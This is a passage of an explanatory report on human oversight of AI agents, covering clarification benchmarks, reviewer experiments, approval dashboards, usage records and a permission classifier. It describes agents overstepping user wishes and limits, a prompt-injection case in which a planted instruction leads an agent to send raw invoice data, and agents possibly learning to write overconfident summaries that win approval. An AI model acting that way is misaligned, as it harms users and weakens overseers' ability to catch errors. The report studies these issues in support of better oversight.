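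A company's own records may be more useful. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from its past runs. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps where a failed run often shows no obvious errors, this method scored an average of 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.72 for the models' own stated confidence. Both estimates come after the run has ended, so the shop could use them to decide which refunds need a review only if the harness holds each payment until the estimate is ready.

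### Missing facts, unclear wishes and limits on authority

In the tests so far, the agents could not get more information. In a business, an agent may lack a fact (which of two kettles the customer means), not know what the manager wants (a refund or a new lid), or lack the authority to act (a €60 refund when its limit is €50). The agent can often look up a missing fact, but only the manager can say what she wants or give permission.

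Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, removed roughly these three kinds of information separately. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. They then ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four different harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. The effects differed sharply by type:

| What was unclear | Main effect, compared with complete instructions |
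|---|---|
| Goal (what the person wants) | Agents completed the task less often, by 57 percentage points |
| Context (facts needed for the work) | Agents used about 67,000 more tokens per run |
| Constraints (what the agent may do) | Agents completed the task almost as often (2 points less) but kept within the limits far less often (73 points less) |

Some agents that didn't complete a task with an unclear goal had stopped to ask, which may be what a manager would want. The result for constraints is more worrying, but it doesn't show that the agents disobeyed, because the scoring included limits that nobody had told them about. An agent has more reason to ask about an unclear goal than about a missing limit, because only the unclear goal tends to hold up the work.

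Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. By this estimate, asking could get unfinished work done but would not prevent most breaches of the limits. So the shop can't rely on escalation to enforce its refund limit and still needs the cap in the harness. How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models, so a business has to test the model and harness together.

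Agents also have trouble when someone is there to answer. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) adapts AppWorld into 516 tasks that an agent can't complete properly without talking to the user. The agent may have to ask which of several shirts to return, report that the larger size is out of stock, or get approval because the price has gone up. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks. It completed 78.1% when it was given everything the user knew at the start, so about 36 percentage points of its failures came from the conversation rather than the apps. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% overall and 35.7% of the tasks that combined two or three of these problems.

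### Asking too little and asking too much

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) score agents both for asking too little and for asking too much. They took 300 programming tasks and database queries and removed or made unclear three to five details in each. One query, for example, is for "quick" pit stops, with no definition of "quick". The agent usually finds these gaps only after starting work, and can then ask a simulated colleague a question.

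The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts. Without the option to ask, success was 5% or less because Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that their reference models could solve more often than that by guessing.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, may ask | Code, full information | Code, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
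| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The newer GPT-5.5 solved 27% of the queries and 32% of the code tasks when it could ask. That is a large gain on code, but about two thirds of the code tasks remained unsolved.

These drops make the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent has to find every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the queries. If it had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual 39%. The 61% figure is more relevant to a business whose cases usually have one gap.

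Trinh and colleagues score agents on recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that address a real gap. Low recall means the agent asks too little, and low precision means it asks too much. On the queries, Claude and GPT-5.4 both had a precision of 54%, but GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps. Gemini asked about 59% of them, with a precision of 36% and 6.6 questions per task. The overall score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores 14.5%.

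Ask-F1 gives needless questions and missed gaps the same weight, though few businesses would. Suppose that ten of the shop's cases each have one gap, that a question costs €6 and that a missed gap costs €200. An agent that asks 30 questions and finds nine gaps scores 45% and costs €380. An agent that asks five questions, all of them good, scores higher, at 67%, but costs €1,030. The shop should calculate the costs from recall and precision and ignore the combined score.

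To measure needless questions properly, a test also needs tasks where nothing is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 software problems, each in its full form and as a summary without the important details. When the instructions required agents to ask questions about the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%. Asking raised success by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone.

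Vijayvargiya and colleagues then let the agents choose whether to ask, showing them either the summary or the full description at random. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly on 8% of the full descriptions. When the instruction said that success depended on having all the details, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. With the same wording, Llama asked on 93% of the full descriptions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording. A company therefore needs to retest its prompt when it changes models.

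Even Claude's low error rates would look worse in a shop, where few cases have something missing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund claims lack a detail needed to decide them. An agent that misses 18% of those and asks needlessly about 3% of the rest would ask the manager 41 useful questions and 29 needless ones. With the neutral instruction, it would ask 28 useful questions and 76 needless ones. The shop could measure its own rates by removing the deciding detail from half of 100 closed refund claims and counting the agent's missed and needless questions.

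The content of the questions matters too. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It learned nearly as much with about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that unnecessary questions can harm the work by filling the context window with irrelevant answers.

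Models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question that addressed a gap and a smaller penalty for each one that didn't. After training, it found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on queries alone also improved its questions about code, which suggests the skill is partly general, though each test used only 30 new tasks.

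### What the simulated people leave out

In the benchmarks where the agent gets a reply, it comes from a language model that has been given the right answers. This model replies immediately at any hour and doesn't tire. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. A human manager may misread the question or may not have decided what she wants. None of these tests shows what an agent does during a six-hour wait, or whether it acts sensibly on a hurried reply such as "fine, but not like last time".

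These simulated people also lose no time when they are interrupted. Precision counts unnecessary questions, but not the minutes a manager needs to get back to what she was doing. It also treats a question that takes two seconds to answer the same as one that takes an hour. The tests leave out the reviewer's own mistakes, which lower the threshold for asking.

Most of the tasks are short. Huang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes, and the repairs that Kaddour and colleagues studied took up to about 15 minutes. A purchasing agent works for months and meets the same question many times, so it matters whether it remembers the answer, but the agents in these tests start afresh with each task.

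Many of the instructions also reveal that something may be missing. In *LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks with information removed, the prompt warns the agent that an automatic grader will check its output and tells it to use a tool to ask for missing details. An agent in a shop rarely gets such a reminder just before a doubtful refund. Agents therefore probably ask more often in these tests than in ordinary work, where usage records are a better measure of how often they ask.

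## Experiments with people who review agents' work

The simulated people in those tests are given the right answers, but a manager who opens a refund request has to work out the right answer from what her screen shows. In experiments, people who review agents' work let many errors through, often feeling sure they have checked properly. A better screen can reduce the errors, but it can also make people more confident without making them more accurate.

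### What a review dashboard can show

A review dashboard can combine several kinds of display, each of which tells the manager something different.

| Display | What the manager can find out | Example from the kitchenware shop |
|---|---|---|
| Queue of pending decisions | What is waiting for her, and for how long | The €900 order for frying pans, waiting since 7 a.m. |
| Plan | What the agent intends to do | Check the claim, look for earlier refunds, pay €38 |
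| Trace | What the agent did at each step | All seven requests in the kettle case |
| Summary | How the case stands | Card expired, waiting for the customer's reply |
| Before-and-after comparison | What an action changes | Saucepans on order: 40 before, 80 after |
| Evidence for each claim | Whether the agent's account is true | The customer's photograph beside the words "cracked lid" |

*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a dashboard for programmers who run several coding agents at once. It sorts tasks into finished, current and upcoming work, with a one-line summary of what each agent is doing. A card turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs attention, for example because of an error or a question. In the shop, this dashboard would probably have flagged the saucepan orders, because the supplier's website returned an error each time. It wouldn't flag a refund agent that misreads the rule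 about broken lids, because nothing in that agent's work looks faulty.

Approval prompts often show a command without explaining its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the incidents. In the shop, a prompt might read "submit order 4471" when the manager needs to know that 40 more saucepans will arrive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether people can recover from the action, which the cost rule also takes into account.

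According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the simplest approval prompts offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the reviewer add comments or changes. With only two buttons, a manager who would rather send a new lid than give a refund has to deny the refund and explain why somewhere else.

### Three studies of people checking a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested several of these displays in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code for its user, and its screen shows a plan, a trace, short summaries and screenshots.

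In the first study, participants used the ordinary screen and ran three tasks at the same time. Participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, excluding runs that ended in technical problems or ran out of time. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in the cart, although the cart held only two. Participants also found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

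In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. One of three summaries replaced the long trace, though participants could still open it. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, which the researchers call a specification, listed the requirements a correct answer must meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

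| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price there, while a list of assumptions can reveal the agent's guess.

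For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer. The counts of missed and rejected answers below are calculated from the paper's averages.

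| | Ordinary screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new screen helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more. They were also more confident when they missed an error, though with only 12 participants this rise is only just distinguishable from chance. A plausible cause is that the researchers filled in the requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. A business that has an agent write its own checklist would have the same problem. The shop's dashboard should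 tick "card charged back" only when the payment company's record confirms it.

### What an approval request should say

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built an approval screen that takes its facts from recorded tool calls instead of the agent's account. They focused on actions that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction planted in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

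Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four screens. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
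| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

According to the statement, the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether that was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance, and reviewers did equally badly with both screens (7 of 30 approved) when the violation depended on a link across several steps. The statements in the study were also always correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would produce them, it detected 89% of violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about roughly one in nine.

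Reviewing the shop's 300 daily requests would take the manager two and three quarter hours with the consequence screen, compared with an hour and twenty minutes with the short description. If three of the requests were unsafe, then at the rates in the experiment, the consequence screen would lead her to stop about one more unsafe action a day but also refuse 17 more legitimate requests. That is worthwhile for letters to lawyers but not for €38 refunds. The true rates would differ, because people who see an unsafe request every other time are probably more suspicious than a manager who sees one in a hundred.

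People can also approve too much even when they are well informed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let through routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. People in a third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

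People who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones. Those with the screening model blocked 54%, and those with their own rules blocked 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions waited until the agent made a request. They then approved 67% of the excessive requests that reached them, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. Perhaps having written rules made the remaining requests seem legitimate, but the experiment can't show that. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

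Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful either. The screening model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and referred all seven excessive actions to people, who still approved 46% of them. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so tiredness is unlikely to explain this. The "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions without anyone having to review them. The shop's manager could put her ban on unrequested shop credit in the harness so that it, too, is enforced automatically.

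### Checking without testing

Many reviewers who miss errors have checked the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

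In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic tests. In 23 cases, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise it. One task involved a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, the manager learns little by rereading the refund agent's explanation, and more by choosing a case that would come out differently if the agent had misunderstood the rule.

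Reviewers who were more skilled in Python, the programming language used, fixed more of the faults, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When the hidden fault came straight after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, a manager who has just dealt with the saucepan orders will check the next few cases carefully and then go back to checking as she did before.

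### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first decision, because she sees the agent's answer before forming her own view and uses that answer as her starting point. The participant who believed the log about the pizza order had no particular reason to be tired, but still took the agent's account as fact.

Approval fatigue builds up with repetition. In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused a dangerous command less often later in a session. Some people stop reviewing altogether and switch on auto-approve, as users had in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect only tiredness or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust.

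People who watch work instead of doing it lose situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what is going on in a system. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied developers who supervise coding agents. Some of the developers had become so distant from the code that they struggled to fix even simple problems in it. The paper argues that most earlier research used artificial checking tasks.

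The usual remedy for fatigue, having the harness send the manager fewer cases, can make this last problem worse. She is fresher for each case but knows less about what normal refunds look like. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983) describes the underlying difficulty in industrial systems. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to supervise it and step in when it fails. But people acquire and keep the skills for stepping in by doing the routine work, so supervisors get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable.

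### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. They argue that good oversight takes knowledge of the task, critical judgement and awareness of what the agent is doing. People who delegate their work exercise these abilities less, so overseeing agents gradually makes them worse at it.

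They add that the damage could also affect the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training rewards the agent for being easy to approve. The shop's refund agent might learn that a confident two-line summary is approved in ten seconds, whereas one that mentions a doubt leads to questions. Its summaries would become more confident without its decisions improving, and the manager would have even less information for judging those decisions.

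The evidence for the two parts of this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay isn't the same as reviewing an agent, and none of the experiments described above followed reviewers for months. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. A single session can't rule out a slow decline, but the improvement suggests that reviewers can learn if someone tells them what they missed. The training loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call potential. Research showing that people prefer models that agree with them gives it some indirect support.

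One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Participants did get better at checking between rounds, which slightly supports the objection. But they didn't learn when to doubt their own work, since their confidence in it barely changed after they saw their mistakes (4.2 out of 5 before and 4.1 after).

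Another objection is that better tools will be enough. The authors agree that tools help but say that reviewers must still read explanations attentively, that explanations can create unjustified trust, and that no screen relieves exhaustion. The experiments support both sides. In the invoice study, volunteers approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the best screen as with the worst, but the new screen for Magentic-UI mainly made people faster and more confident.

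Mitchell and colleagues reject a last objection, that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will remove the need for oversight. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliable systems and that current rules require oversight anyway. They add that training on human preferences passes the judgement of inattentive reviewers on to the system. Even an agent built to do what people intend can't take account of a preference that nobody has expressed. In the kettle case, for example, the manager didn't decide that she would rather send a new lid until she had read the case.

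### Remedies for reviewers

The paper lists remedies for developers and employers. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, and few have been tested directly with people who supervise agents.

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's. The dashboard shows the manager the customer's message, the photograph and the order, and she writes "refund", "new lid" or "refuse" before it shows the agent's proposal. This prevents the agent's answer from becoming her starting point and leaves a record of how often she would have decided differently. Experiments on people who take advice from AI support this method, but those people decided one question at a time and weren't following an agent through a long job. The method also makes each review slower, and people may dislike it, so the shop could use it for ten refunds a day instead of all of them.

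In batch review, an agent finishes a sensible unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This can reveal patterns that are hard to see when approving actions one at a time, such as the 30 mistaken refunds for broken lids. But the money may already be gone by then, unless the harness holds payments until the review is over. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) uses simulated agents to compare a related pair of options, confirming at intermediate points and confirming only at the end. It covers when to check within one task, so the case for reviewing many finished jobs together still rests mostly on practical reasoning.

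An employer can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by putting known mistakes in the queue, such as a refund for an order that never existed. If the reviewer misses the mistake, the harness must block the payment. Experiments with agents already use this method to measure oversight, as *Looks Fine to Me* does with hidden faults, but they haven't established that regular planted errors keep people alert at work. If alertness fades after one normal case, an occasional planted error would measure attention but do little to sustain it. A reviewer who catches six out of ten planted errors might have a true rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%, and narrowing that range to between 50% and 70% takes around 100 planted errors.

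With rotation, people alternate between reviewing and other work, including doing the agents' task themselves without AI. The manager could answer a few customers herself each week. This would give her a rest from approvals and keep her familiar with ordinary complaints. The fall in refusals in Anthropic's test is a reason to change reviewers before fatigue sets in, but it doesn't show how long a break they need. Bainbridge's argument and the better results of skilled programmers both support regular practice at the task, though neither is a test of rotation among people who oversee agents. Each change of reviewer also takes time, because the new person has to find out what the agents are doing.

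Employers can also choose reviewers who don't gain from approving the work. If a buyer's bonus depends on fast deliveries, someone else should approve the purchasing agent's large orders. This principle comes from organisational design rather than from experiments with agents, and the volunteers in these studies had nothing to gain from approving. It is hardest to follow in a small business, where one manager both wants the work done and checks it. She could ask her accountant to review a sample each month.

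Planted errors, rotation and separate roles share the advantage that they don't depend on a tired reviewer noticing that she is tired. But some ways of checking on reviewers, such as recording how long each review takes and how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent, amount to workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such data can end up in performance evaluations, and that people adjust their behaviour to whatever the employer measures. For example, a reviewer who is timed can leave the screen open while doing something else.

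Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity, the most intrusive measurements, but neither reliably predicted who would find the faults. Time spent on the task was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed a fault and 5.8 when they missed it. A company that wants to know whether its reviews work could therefore leave out the sensors, plant errors, and report results for the whole team instead of for each person.

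## Usage records: how often people approve, interrupt and get asked

The reviewers in those experiments worked on someone else's task for an hour or two. Companies that make coding agents have records of people supervising agents on their own projects for months. These records cover millions of interactions and show how often people step in, but they can't show how often people should have stepped in, because nobody has marked which of the agents' actions were wrong.

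### What Anthropic counted

The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and see how long the agent worked and who stopped it. On the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own agents, they could see only separate tool calls, so they took a random sample of 998,481. Claude made the classifications that required judgement, such as how complex a task was, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the material themselves.

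A turn in Claude Code lasts from the user's request until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

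| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
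| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can tell, to some extent, when a task is uncertain. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Only tests with known gaps can measure how often this happens.

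On the public API, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop for 73%, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. In the kitchenware shop, for example, it might count the customer complaining about her kettle as the human in the loop, although no employee is present. But the figure also misses any review that a company does later in a system Anthropic can't see.

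The 0.8% average for irreversible actions is a poor guide for a shop. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and the shop's agents send at least one message in each of their 150 daily conversations, so at least 14% of their 1,050 daily requests are irreversible. The API average is lower partly because software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, and programmers can usually undo a change to code. The average may also rise, since the security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which tools for taking action grew from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months.

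People appeared to take part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who delegate more, probably bring harder tasks. By the cost rule, people should be more involved where the agent is more likely to be wrong, unless mistakes there are easy to undo. We can't tell from the data whether mistakes on the complex tasks were easy to undo.

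### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The technology news site The Decoder was more sceptical about the same numbers, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

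Anthropic's comparison covers only interruptions, but a new user can also stop the agent by refusing a permission prompt. Suppose she sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them, the rate that Anthropic later reported for users as a whole. She then refuses something in about 9% of turns and interrupts in 5%, so she may stop the agent in as many as 14% of turns. An experienced user on auto-approve sees no prompts and interrupts in 9% of turns. On these assumptions, experienced users may stop the agent less often than new users, even though they interrupt it nearly twice as often.

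The published figures also don't establish that the same experienced users both auto-approve more and interrupt more. More than half of experienced users' sessions may still run without full auto-approve, and the extra interruptions could come from those sessions. If so, some experienced users watch closely while others have stopped watching. Anthropic would need to publish the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone to settle this.

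Heavy users may also have supervised differently from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

The case is weaker still because only 32% of interruptions supplied context or a correction. Some of the others came from people who were tired of waiting or already had what they needed. If the 32% share is the same at every level of experience, interruptions that supply context or a correction rise with experience from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

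There is some evidence for the favourable reading from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among customers, however, Anthropic treats more interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. These interpretations may both be correct, but if so, supervision can't be judged by the number of interventions alone.

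Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured users' knowledge of the task instead of their time with the tool. Claude rated this expertise in about 400,000 sessions. An accountant who had never programmed could rate as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to follow. Each prompt led to about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others.

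People who know the subject seem to direct agents better, even when they delegate more. This fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where skill in Python helped people find faults but experience with AI agents did not. However, the measure of expertise is partly circular. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse, and a session that goes well gives the user more chances to look competent. For the shop, the finding suggests that a supervisor who has handled refunds would be a better choice than one who has only used agents for a long time.

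In records from outside Anthropic, by contrast, people objected mostly after the fact. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code and the rest from other agents. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, about ten times as often, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure after it had stopped. Objecting afterwards works for code, because a programmer can still reject it before using it, but an agent that issues refunds would already have paid the customer.

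Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because Anthropic only compared how often Claude asked questions with how often people interrupted it, and interruptions are also rare. The users in Baumann's study had chosen to share their work, and a language model classified their pushback, so the exact percentages may not apply to other programmers.

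Both sets of records mostly cover software, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. The shop has no such test for whether a customer deserved a refund. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower where checking the work takes as much skill as doing it.

### A classifier in place of the approval prompt

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in 2026, it reported that users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%. High approval rates don't prove that people weren't reading the prompts, since most commands are safe. But at 20 seconds per prompt, a user who refuses one in 33 spends 11 minutes reviewing for each refusal. Many users had stopped reviewing prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time, perhaps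 because they have opinions about the questions a plan raises.

Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Reading files and editing them within the project require no check. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go through a quick filter that tends to block uncertain cases. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again, reasoning step by step. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. People would benefit from the same protection, since participants in the Magentic-UI study readily believed the agent's account.

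When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands control back to the user. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the harness ends the run instead. This escalation doesn't depend on the agent noticing its own problem.

When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4% of them by mistake. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic found all 52 because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed.

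In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A programmer who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. Similarly, the shop's manager might write "sort out the Jensen order" and find that the agent has cancelled it.

The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. If the shop's agents made 300 payments and outgoing messages a day, three of them unsafe, and the same rates applied, the full classifier would block one ordinary action a day and miss an unsafe one every other day. The filter alone would block 25 ordinary actions a day and miss an unsafe one every five days. If a person reviewed everything the filter flagged, at €6 a review, the extra reviews would pay for themselves once a missed unsafe action cost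 more than about €460. The shop would have to measure its own rates first, because Anthropic's come from coding.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. In usage records from now on, a user who lets the agent run without approvals may simply never have changed the settings, whereas in February that user would have chosen to. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase probably comes from removing the approval prompts, since the agent had to wait at each one.

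### What the classifier still misses

In the experiment where paid testers refused less often as a session went on, Anthropic also compared them with auto mode's classifier. The 1,053 testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review those commands would have raised the total stopped from 89% to 90%. Businesses therefore can't assume that a human check added after an automatic one will catch what the automatic one missed.

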